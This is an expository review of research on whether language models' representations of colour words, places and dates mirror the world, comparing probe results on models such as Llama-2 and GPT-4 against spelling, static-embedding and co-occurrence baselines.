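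Single words such as "red" are an easy case. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) uses 953,522 English colour descriptions of up to five words, collected from a website where anyone can name a colour. It scores each description for how subjective and how concrete its wording is. "Red pine brown" counts as concrete and "mysterious skyscape" as abstract, while "mathematically perfect purple" has the highest possible subjectivity score.

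For BERT, RoBERTa and T5 (another text-only model), the match with colour space was low overall and fell as subjectivity rose. FastText was again competitive with them. With BERT, the probe's mean score was 0.40 for descriptions that contained a colour word and 0.38 for the rest, about half of the selectivity that Abdou's group found with 18 shared names. The match was better within a single theme. In a sample of yellows, descriptions about the sun scored 0.81 and descriptions about bananas scored 0.74, but descriptions about the sun, bananas and taxis together scored 0.45.

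The models did much better at comparing descriptions. After seeing nine completed examples, they filled the gap in sentences like "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper" by choosing from 81 comparatives such as "darker" and "lighter". They often ranked the correct word first, and subjectivity made little difference. A model can thus order two descriptions by lightness even though no linear map takes their vectors to the right points in colour space.

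Loyola and colleagues took the mixed results as evidence that models need actual grounding. But they had no human baseline, and a sighted reader probably could not guess which colour someone had called "mysterious skyscape". The low scores may show only that such names carry little information about colour for anyone.

### Matching colours without their names

In all of these comparisons, the researcher already knows which vector belongs to "red" and checks it against the red chips. The structural reply to the octopus argument has a harder requirement, that the pattern of similarities alone identifies which item is which. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) tested this for colour in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*.

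They had ratings of how different 93 colours look from one another, from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour as a hex code, which is an RGB code in another notation. This produced a 93 × 93 table D of human dissimilarities and a table D′ for each model. With the labels removed, an algorithm looked for the assignment Γ of human colours to model colours that makes this sum as small as possible:

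Σ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² · Γᵢⱼ · Γₖₗ

Γᵢⱼ is the weight on the hypothesis that colour i in the human table is colour j in the model's. The sum is small when colours that people find alike are matched to colours that the model rates alike. Such searches can get stuck, so the researchers ran 500 from different starting points and kept the best. They restored the labels only afterwards, to count the correct matches.

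| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation, labels known | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 |
| Colour-blind participants | 0.57 | 7 of 93 |

Random matching would identify one colour in 93. A correlation of 0.71 can therefore go with an almost complete failure to identify individual colours, which makes the correlations in the other studies less impressive than they look. GPT-4's success is remarkable, but it doesn't establish much about text-only models, because the researchers chose GPT-4 partly to explore the effect of visual input. The version of GPT-4 that rated colour patches instead of codes did slightly worse. GPT-3.5 is the better test case, and there the algorithm found roughly the right neighbourhood but seldom the right colour. The ratings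 also show only how a model judges colours when asked, not how its activations are arranged.

### Hue circles in current models

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked for a specific shape in the vectors of an OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into 3,072 numbers. They gave it colour names from an online survey, leaving out pale and greyish colours and names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and reduced the vectors to the three dimensions along which they vary most. The points fell roughly around a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

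The claim that "the model has a colour wheel" could mean two things. The weaker claim is that the points form a loop with the hues in the right order, however bent or stretched the loop is. Mathematicians call this kind of match a *homeomorphism*. The stronger claim is that distances along the loop are proportional to distances around the wheel, which makes the match an *isometry* up to scale. This follows if the similarity of two nearby vectors depends only on how far apart their hues are, because any route around the loop is a chain of short steps, all scaled by the same factor.

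The stronger claim held up well for the days of the year, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two kinds of distance, but the researchers call it only "weakly plausible" for colours. The reduction to a few dimensions also matters. The discarded dimensions had clear structure, so the model evidently stores more about colour words than their hue.

Drawing a loop through points also does not show that anything lies between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined the well-known ring of weekdays in language models and found seven separate clusters with empty space between them. There are far more colour names than weekdays, so they may fill their loop better, but this needs checking.

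Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared distances between colour activations with human similarity judgements across the layers of two Llama models, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. The match was closest in the early-middle layers, where the activations formed a clear colour circle, and weakened later. But the prompts gave the colours as hex codes such as #9B081A, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue. A model could therefore build the circle partly from the digits, so the result provides little evidence about colour words.

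In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used colour names, including 8,521 plain descriptions such as "dark green" in ten languages and 21,364 figurative ones in six. They tested five text-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and one model that also takes images. They compared the models' representations with the perceptual colour space CIELAB using centred kernel alignment, a measure on which 1 means that the two have identical patterns of similarity. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at their best layers and between 0.08 and 0.17 at their last layers.

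They describe this as a window of perceptual structure in the early and middle layers. In three of the five text-only models, however, the best layer for these samples was layer 0, where each token still has the same vector in every text. In those models, the match was already present in the static embeddings, and later layers weakened it. The match was also three to four times stronger for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal". This is to be expected at layer 0, where each description's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. The vectors for "dark green" and "light green" are close because the descriptions share a word, and the colours are fairly close because people call both of them green.

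The researchers also report that a probe could tell warm from cool colours with up to 96.7% accuracy, and that layers with a better CIELAB match do better at such tasks. The evidence for this general claim is weak, because 15 of 120 correlations between geometry and accuracy were statistically significant and about six would be expected by chance.

### What the colour geometry resembles

CIELAB summarizes how colours look to people, so matching it does not by itself show a match with surfaces. The geometry of colour words might mirror at least three things: *surface reflectance* (the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength), *human similarity judgements*, and *naming practice* (which words speakers apply to which colours, and how consistently). These overlap, since reflectance affects how things look and people mostly give similar-looking things the same name.

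Reflectance has the least support. None of these studies compared activations with measured reflectances, but the hue loop is indirect evidence against a physical target. Wavelengths run in a line from red to violet, and no single wavelength looks purple. The loop closes because purple looks to humans like both red and blue. Reflectance also distinguishes surfaces that look identical to the eye but reflect different mixtures of light. Modell and colleagues note that the model arranged colours in a cycle of hues, although other systems might have used wavelength or RGB.

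The strongest evidence from similarity judgements is the match found without using colour names. GPT-4's ratings fit those of people with typical vision much better than CIELAB does, so GPT-4 was not simply applying the standard formula. Its ratings did not align with those of colour-blind participants, matching only one colour out of 93, although colour-blind people speak the same language as everyone else. GPT-4 had learned how the majority rates colours, and perhaps how it sees them. However, GPT-4 may have learned from images, and the corresponding result for GPT-3.5 is weak.

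For models trained only on text, how people name colours explains more of the findings than how colours look. The geometry fits warm colours better than cool ones, whereas it should fit both equally well if it mirrored how colours look. The difference would make sense if the vectors depend on how people use the words, because speakers name warm colours more precisely. The fit also depends on basic colour terms and is weakened by fixed phrases like "Red Army", which supports the same explanation.

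Loyola and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their multilingual results, but their argument is less secure. At layer 0 the geometries for different languages agreed at 0.56 to 0.71, far above their match with CIELAB, and they infer that models learn a shared geometry of colour language rather than of perception. However, a model should match itself in another language better than it matches an outside standard. The agreement could also come from loanwords and word fragments that the languages share, or from their speakers having the same kind of eyes.

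*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the hues English speakers call green bunch together on the hue loop in vision language models, and attributes this to language. It compares the loop with the hue circle of HSV, a simple recalculation of RGB, which spreads the greens over a wide arc even though they look much alike. Human similarity judgements would also predict the bunching.

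Whether a match between a model's colour geometry and human similarity judgements would count as distal content depends partly on what colours are. Some philosophers identify a surface's colour with its reflectance, which makes the judgements facts about observers rather than about colours. Others hold that to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. On that view, the similarities people see among colours are part of what colours are, so a geometry that mirrored them could be about colours. Naming practice is textual on either view, so a geometry that followed it where it departs from perception would favour the textual reading.

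Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, where English has one. If a model's geometry follows naming, light and dark blue should be further apart for Russian prompts than for English ones, by more than the small differences that psychologists find between Russian and English speakers' perception. The multilingual data of Loyola and colleagues include 200 Russian descriptions, but their main comparison averages over all pairs of languages, so it does not isolate the blues.

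## Places and dates decoded from activations

Places and dates are a clearer test than colours of whether a model's geometry resembles the world. A city's latitude and longitude don't depend on anyone's opinion, and most famous historical figures have a known year of death. Researchers can also test tens of thousands of names.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 cities into sentences such as "He lives in X" and fitted probes to predict each city's coordinates from its activations. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with static Word2Vec vectors as a baseline. The average error was 2,500 to 5,000 km, accurate enough to identify the continent but little more. Linear probes had a lower average error than probes fitted to shuffled coordinates, by 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for the larger BERT and 36% for GPT-2. When the probe was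 a small neural network, Word2Vec did best on cities. They concluded that language models encode only limited geographic information, though the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

### Six datasets and a spelling baseline

The largest model in that study had 345 million parameters, and Meta's Llama-2-70B has about 200 times as many. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, thought small size was the likely reason for the poor results. They tested base Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller models from the Pythia family.

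Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three sets of places and three sets of dated items. The largest set of places has 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other sites around the world, and the other two cover the United States and New York City. The dated items are 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The researchers ran each name or headline through the model on its own, recorded the activation at its last token in every layer, and fitted ridge regressions to predict its coordinates or date.

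The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Llama-2 scored much higher than Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attributed to Llama-2's larger training corpus (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion). The table gives R² on held-out names for linear probes 60% of the way through the layers.

It also includes a baseline from Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, that uses no language model. Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained regressions on those counts, using the same training and test names. The regressions can pick up, for example, that a place with "abad" in its name is probably in South Asia or Iran.

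| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

An R² of 0.911 for world places is less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of it can be obtained from the letters in the names. But the probes on Llama-2-7B and 70B accounted for about 70% and 77% of the variance that spelling did not explain. Garg treats these shares as approximate, partly because a better method of predicting location from spelling would raise the baseline.

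Small neural network probes did little better than linear ones. On world places with the 70B model, they raised R² only from 0.911 to 0.926, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. Their conclusion may not hold for every model or task. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), nonlinear probes recovered positions more accurately than linear ones.

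Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name gave about the same R² as the name alone. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it by a smaller amount.

Probes cannot show that a model uses a direction, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for individual neurons that track location or date and altered some of them.

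### A map that exists only in the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a more basic problem themselves. A probe learns from true coordinates, so it might supply the geography that it appears to find. Suppose that a model stores nothing about a place except its country, with a separate direction for each one. In a toy version with three countries, every Norwegian city has the activation (1, 0, 0), every Italian city (0, 1, 0) and every Kenyan city (0, 0, 1). A probe fitted to enough cities would settle on something like each country's central latitude as its weights:

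latitude = 62·x₁ + 43·x₂ + 0·x₃

| City | Activation | Predicted latitude | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (1, 0, 0) | 62 | 60 |
| Bergen | (1, 0, 0) | 62 | 60 |
| Rome | (0, 1, 0) | 43 | 42 |
| Milan | (0, 1, 0) | 43 | 45 |
| Nairobi | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Mombasa | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −4 |

The model represents its three countries as equally far apart, so Norway is no closer to Italy than to Kenya. The probe still scores an R² of 0.99 on these six cities, and with a second set of weights for longitude it would produce a passable map, because all the geography is in the probe's weights, which the researcher derived from an atlas.

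Leaving a whole country out of the fitting data would reveal the problem. A probe fitted without any Italian cities would have no useful weight for x₂, so it would put every Italian city at the same default point. Testing on new cities in countries the probe was fitted on would not reveal the problem, because Trondheim would have the same activation as Oslo.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on the real models, leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored it with *proximity error*, the share of all predicted points that lie closer to a place's true location than its own predicted point does. A perfect map scores 0 and random predictions score 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country, and 0.164 when it did not. For US states, it rose from 0.121 to 0.188.

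The error more than doubled for countries but stayed well below chance. The probe usually placed the left-out countries in the right direction but not at the right distance. The paper presents this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. Consistent with this account, probes fitted to only the directions along which the activations vary most needed far fewer directions to put places in nearly the right order than to predict their coordinates accurately.

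The test rules out the toy model, in which countries have nothing in common. But a real model's country features probably overlap. Portugal and Spain share neighbours, history and much vocabulary, so a probe that had learned where Spain is would put an unseen Portugal nearby even if the model did not represent distance. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of features that cross national borders could explain the result. If the overlaps between country features mirrored the distances between countries, though, they would already form a coarse structural correspondence, and the difference between a list of countries and a map would be a matter of degree.

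The probe might also be adding together unrelated directions for different kinds of place, such as one for the latitudes of cities and another for those of lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark left one kind of place at a time out of the probe's training data, and the 70B model's error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. They conjecture that models locate a place by combining nearby reference points at several scales, and that larger models have more of these points.

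### Word vectors in place of activations

Barenholtz repeated the analysis of world places and historical figures with the same names and the same train-test split, but used static word embeddings instead of activations. Averaging the word vectors in each name gave an R² for places of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, R² was between 0.42 and 0.57. He takes this to show that word associations account for much of what researchers had credited to a model of the world.

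Garg's spelling-only baseline weakens that inference. It scored 0.61 on places and 0.60 on historical figures, at least as high as any of the averaged vectors, although Garg also allowed nonlinear regressions and the two studies did not score exactly the same names. With more than 30,000 labelled names, a probe can learn where names containing certain words tend to be, even if the vectors for those words carry no geographical information. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 0.59 comes from word co-occurrence.

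Barenholtz's second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, avoids this problem. It is trained on the English Wikipedia and has a separate vector for each article. Each vector is fitted to predict the words that appear around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. Paris in France and Paris in Texas therefore have different vectors, which don't depend on how the names are spelled. Wikipedia2Vec has vectors for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares all methods on those items only.

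| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
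| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on places and come within 0.11 of Llama-2-7B. They beat Pythia on year of death, where they are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B. No network processes the name, so the words people write around mentions of a place, and the links between articles, are enough to locate it roughly.

The article vectors and Pythia have about the same R² on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares the errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can lower it more than a moderate error on every place. One explanation is that Pythia usually locates a place fairly well but sometimes confuses it with another, while the article vectors always concern the right place but locate it vaguely. If so, the article vectors match Pythia's R² by making fewer large errors, even though they are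 less precise. Llama-2's predictions are about three times as precise as those from the article vectors.

Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favors the article vectors. Someone has already identified the place that each vector represents, whereas a language model has to work out from a few tokens which place a name refers to. The names in the dataset also come from Wikipedia. He presents the article vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can account for most of the result, not as a fair competitor to the language model.

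Latitude and longitude can be decoded more accurately from Llama-2-7B's later layers than from its input vectors. When Barenholtz averaged the input vectors over the tokens of a name, he got 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the level of the static embeddings. By layer 24 both had reached 0.88.

To find what a probe on word vectors could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe similarity to a place name varies with the place's longitude or latitude. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", names further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and names further south are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". For some of these words, the similarity correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

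### Order inside a country

Barenholtz also tested a predictor that was given each place's true country and always guessed that country's average coordinates. It scored an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models. For year of death, a predictor that was given the century scored an R² that rounds to 1.00.

He argues that the language models' advantage over static embeddings therefore lies mostly in assigning places to the right country. Consistent with this, when he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all detail within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

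But the high score for countries is due as much to how R² works as to the models. Countries are small compared with the globe, so 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries rather than within them. Predicting each place's latitude from its country's average would therefore give an R² of 0.96, and a perfect map could add only 0.04. A representation with a detailed map of every country could score almost the same as one that had only the countries' average positions.

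Barenholtz used a more sensitive test that measures accuracy only within countries. He subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. Predictions based only on a place's country would score 0. GloVe scored 0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 and 0.23, which is better but still poor.

A probe on Llama-2 ordered places within their countries considerably better when Barenholtz removed the countries from the activations themselves. He predicted each activation from the place's country, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe could not locate places on the globe (R² was at most 0.01), but its within-country correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia they were 0.47 and 0.49. Presumably the first probe did worse because nearly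 all the variation it had to fit was between countries, and the weights that best separate countries are not the best for separating north from south within a country.

This is the best evidence in the reanalysis that the models represent location in more detail than country alone. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation within countries. Static embeddings explain only part of the correlation, since removing everything that GloVe predicts beyond country identity lowered Llama-2's figures to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

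State or province identity could still account for the order within countries, though. A probe could put Texan places south of Montanan ones by adding up "is in state X" features. For about a quarter of the world places, the name includes the state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Barenholtz removed only country identity. Removing state and province identity as well would show whether any geographic order remains within them.

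### Leaving out a continent

Gurnee and Tegmark's test left out one country at a time, so the probe usually had training data from neighboring countries. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and every method failed. Across the five continents, Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average location. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees.

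The probe's failure on the held-out continent is strong evidence against a single direction in Llama-2's activations that tracks longitude evenly around the globe, because a probe fitted to the other four continents should have been able to extend such a direction to the fifth. It is weaker evidence against a map in some other form. Hardly any of the training places lay far to the west, so the probe had to extrapolate along a straight line well beyond its data, and it could fail if the model's layout were curved or made of regional pieces. The reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture would form such a layout. The failure does not favour the textual reading over the distal one, because the probe could fail in this way whether the model had a map or a set of word associations.

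Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, took nearly the opposite approach and used almost no training data. They worked with commercial embedding models from Google, OpenAI and others, which turn a text into a single vector. To define an axis, they chose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added up the differences:

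d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Each place's score was the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. With two pairs of examples, the scores from a Google model correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94 for a set of well-known places. One mistake was placing the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because replicas of it exist around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

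This method partly answers the worry that probes supply their own geography, because four examples are too few to teach a probe where the world's cities are. In the toy model, subtracting a Kenyan city from a Norwegian one gives the axis (1, 0, −1). Every Italian city scores 0 on it, as would every city in any country added to the model with a direction of its own. The order that Feuerstein and colleagues recovered must therefore come from the arrangement of the vectors. But they did not test static embeddings, so their results do not show whether the arrangement reflects more than word associations.

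They also asked whether longitude forms a loop in the activations. They divided the world's large cities into three stretches, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo and Tokyo back to Manhattan, and ranked the cities in each. The correlations were 0.79, 0.70 and 0.93. They suggest that the strong result for the last stretch, which crosses the date line, may reflect a circular representation. Ranking cities within separate stretches cannot establish this, because three unconnected lines could produce the same correlations.

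### Dates

Leaving out a block of data reduces the probes' accuracy less for dates than for places. For the 70B model, leaving out a century of historical figures raised the proximity error only from 0.115 to 0.119. This was an easier test than leaving out a country, because the probe could interpolate from data on both sides of the missing century.

Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods of roughly equal size and left out each in turn. In this test the language models generalized a little, with an overall R² of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, while Word2Vec, GloVe and the article vectors all scored below zero. Llama-2's median error was about 100 years for the periods 1386–1599 and 1600–1814, which have other periods on both sides, but 509 years for figures who died before 1151 and 337 for those who died after 1814.

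Probes could distinguish figures from different eras but could not order those who died in the same century. Within a century, correlations were at most 0.14 for both the language models and the static vectors. Removing century identity from the activations did not help, although a similar step had helped for places. The correlation for Llama-2 stayed at 0.13.

Songs, films and books look more promising because spelling predicts their release dates poorly, with an R² of 0.16, compared with 0.885 for Llama-2-70B's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the split, so the probe could not learn a creator's dates from one work and apply them to another. Barenholtz did not test this dataset, and a static baseline would be informative. Each title comes with its creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It", so the model could do quite well by recalling when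 the creator was active.

Probes for the dates of songs, films and books also transferred less well from one kind of item to another. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole kind, such as books, out of the training data, the probe's error on the 70B model rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ranked the dates well, and Gurnee and Tegmark think it placed the left-out items too early or too late as a group.

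Feuerstein and colleagues applied their method to State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three pairs of speeches defining the axis, the best model they compared ranked the speeches by date with a Kendall's τ of 0.79. On daily newspaper coverage from May 2020 to October 2025, the axis could place days between the dates that defined it, but could not reliably place earlier or later ones. They concluded that it reflects changes in subject matter "rather than a universal, abstract 'time' axis", which is much what the textual reading predicts.

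### Streets and districts

Gurnee and Tegmark's weakest result was for places within New York City. Llama-2-70B scored 0.359, and when they left out a borough, the proximity error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. They noted that larger models did better and suggested that sufficiently large ones could form detailed models of individual cities. But predicting location from the spelling of the names alone scores 0.33 on this dataset, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37 that includes the 70B model's score. Many of the names contain a borough or a number that indicates roughly where the place is, and Garg points out that larger models might be better at using such clues.

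More recent models also seem to contain little geography at this scale. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave three models the coordinates of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London and asked for a description of each location. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b, which is text-only, and Qwen3.5-9B scored worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly better. But the random descriptions had an advantage, because they shared the listings' style and the score rewards similar wording.

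Chu and colleagues then trained the models on listings from some districts and tested them on others. This tests whether a model has learned a map or only a list, since a list is no help in a district it doesn't cover. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at recalling the listings they had trained on. Models that received each location as a continuous vector, in which nearby places have similar values, did better in new districts. Written coordinates lack this property because two neighbouring points can differ in several digits.

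A linear probe can recover part of a street map even from an untrained transformer. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe predicted the coordinates of held-out Manhattan intersections from a trained transformer's activations with an R² of 0.988. On an untrained network with the same architecture, the R² was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, or about half of the variance. The paper does not test whether the trained model uses this spatial layout.

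## How co-occurrence statistics produce circles, lines and maps

Barenholtz's comparison showed that static word vectors hold enough geographic information to place cities roughly. It doesn't explain why word associations form a map, or why the months form a circle. An experiment on newspapers, done long before transformers existed, gives part of the answer.

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that people tend to discuss neighbouring cities together. They took 50 large US cities and samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, with three to five million words from each. Because many pairs of cities never share a paragraph in samples that small, they used latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of static embeddings. This method counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts to 300 numbers per word. Two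 cities get similar vectors if they occur alongside similar words, even if they never occur together. A second program then placed the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors were close to each other.

The correlation between this plane and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The map is blurry, but it avoids the main weakness of a probe because the program received no coordinates until it had finished. Newspaper reports often open with a city and its state, which might have produced the effect. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other, and found a correlation of 0.32. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their correlation was 0.56. This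 was not significantly better than any of the newspapers, although the students did much better on latitude and longitude taken separately.

The method recovers only relative positions. A mirror image would fit the similarities equally well, as with the circle of months. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) makes the same point about absolute location.

### From counts to coordinates

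Louwerse and Zwaan had a plausible hypothesis and a correlation, but no theory that predicted the shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, supply one. It starts from a table with a row and a column for every word. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the separate words, the entry for the pair is

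Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

If the two words occur together r times as often as they would by chance, this equals 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). It is 0 when r = 1, positive when r is greater than 1, and always between −2 and 2.

Karkada and colleagues showed in 2025 that training Word2Vec comes close to solving the simpler problem of choosing word vectors whose dot products wᵢ·wⱼ match Mᵢⱼ as closely as possible across all pairs of words. The best solution uses the *eigenvectors* of M. An eigenvector is a list v with one number per word, such that multiplying M by v gives v scaled by a constant λ, its eigenvalue. If each word vector has d numbers, training keeps only the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each of these supplies one direction of the embedding, and the coordinate of word i in that direction is √λ·vᵢ.

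Suppose, for example, that the name of each of the four seasons occurs near another mention of itself three times as often as expected by chance, near the name of a neighbouring season 1.22 times as often, and near the name of the opposite season 0.67 times as often. The formula turns these invented ratios into 1, 0.2 and −0.4.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
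| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector. The winter row gives 1·1 + 0.2·0 + (−0.4)·(−1) + 0.2·0 = 1.4, the summer row gives −1.4, and the other two rows give 0, so the matrix multiplies the list by 1.4. By the same arithmetic, (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 1.4, (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.0, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.2. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector, as researchers usually do, removes it. Rescaling each of the others to length 1 and multiplying by √λ gives the following coordinates.

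| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.84 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.84 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.84 | −0.22 |

The first two columns put the seasons at equal steps around a circle, in calendar order. The values in the third column are much smaller and move the points alternately up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. The procedure recovers the cycle of the year using only the numbers in the first table, in which winter is as closely related to autumn as it is to spring.

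### Why the coordinates are waves

The example works because each entry of its table depends only on how many steps apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues make this their main assumption and call it *translation symmetry*. For a set of words with positions xᵢ on some scale, such as the calendar, they assume that

Mᵢⱼ = C(distance between xᵢ and xⱼ)

where C is a single function for the whole set. January and February should then meet about as often, relative to chance, as November and December.

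For items equally spaced around a loop, this assumption forces the eigenvectors to be waves. Shifting every item one step along the loop leaves the table unchanged, so multiplying by the table can't change a wave's length. It can only make the wave taller or shorter, which is the definition of an eigenvector. If x runs from −1 to 1 around the loop, the coordinates of word i are, up to an overall scale,

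(a₁ cos πxᵢ, a₁ sin πxᵢ, a₂ cos 2πxᵢ, a₂ sin 2πxᵢ, a₃ cos 3πxᵢ, …)

The first pair traces a circle once as x goes around the loop, the second pair traces a smaller circle twice, and so on. C determines the sizes aₙ. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so aₙ shrinks as n grows. A plot of the two leading directions therefore shows a clean circle, and the ripples appear only in further dimensions.

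The theory depends on how well its assumption fits real text. Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and found the predicted pattern for both months and years. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the months in a sample of 17 million words. Replacing the value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same interval apart preserved 87% of the variance. The months' positions in the four leading directions matched the predicted ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. Successive months were typically 31° apart on the main circle, close to the predicted 30°.

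Storan and colleagues also show that the reasoning extends beyond calendars, using the chord sequences of 371 Bach chorales and treating the 24 major and minor triads as words. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or turning each one upside down, roughly preserves which chords follow which. From this symmetry, the theory predicts two interlocking circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the chords' positions matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. The result is the *circle of fifths*, an arrangement of keys that music students learn, even though the data contained only chords in order.

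### Lines, maps and what a probe reads

Historical years don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two years falls off as exp(−|Δx|/σ), where Δx is the distance between them on a scale from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and σ sets how slowly the association falls. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave climbs from one end of the date range towards the other, and the next has a single hump in the middle. Plotted against each other, these two waves make an open arch, and faster waves add ripples to it. With σ = 1, the spreads of the points along the first three directions are 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28.

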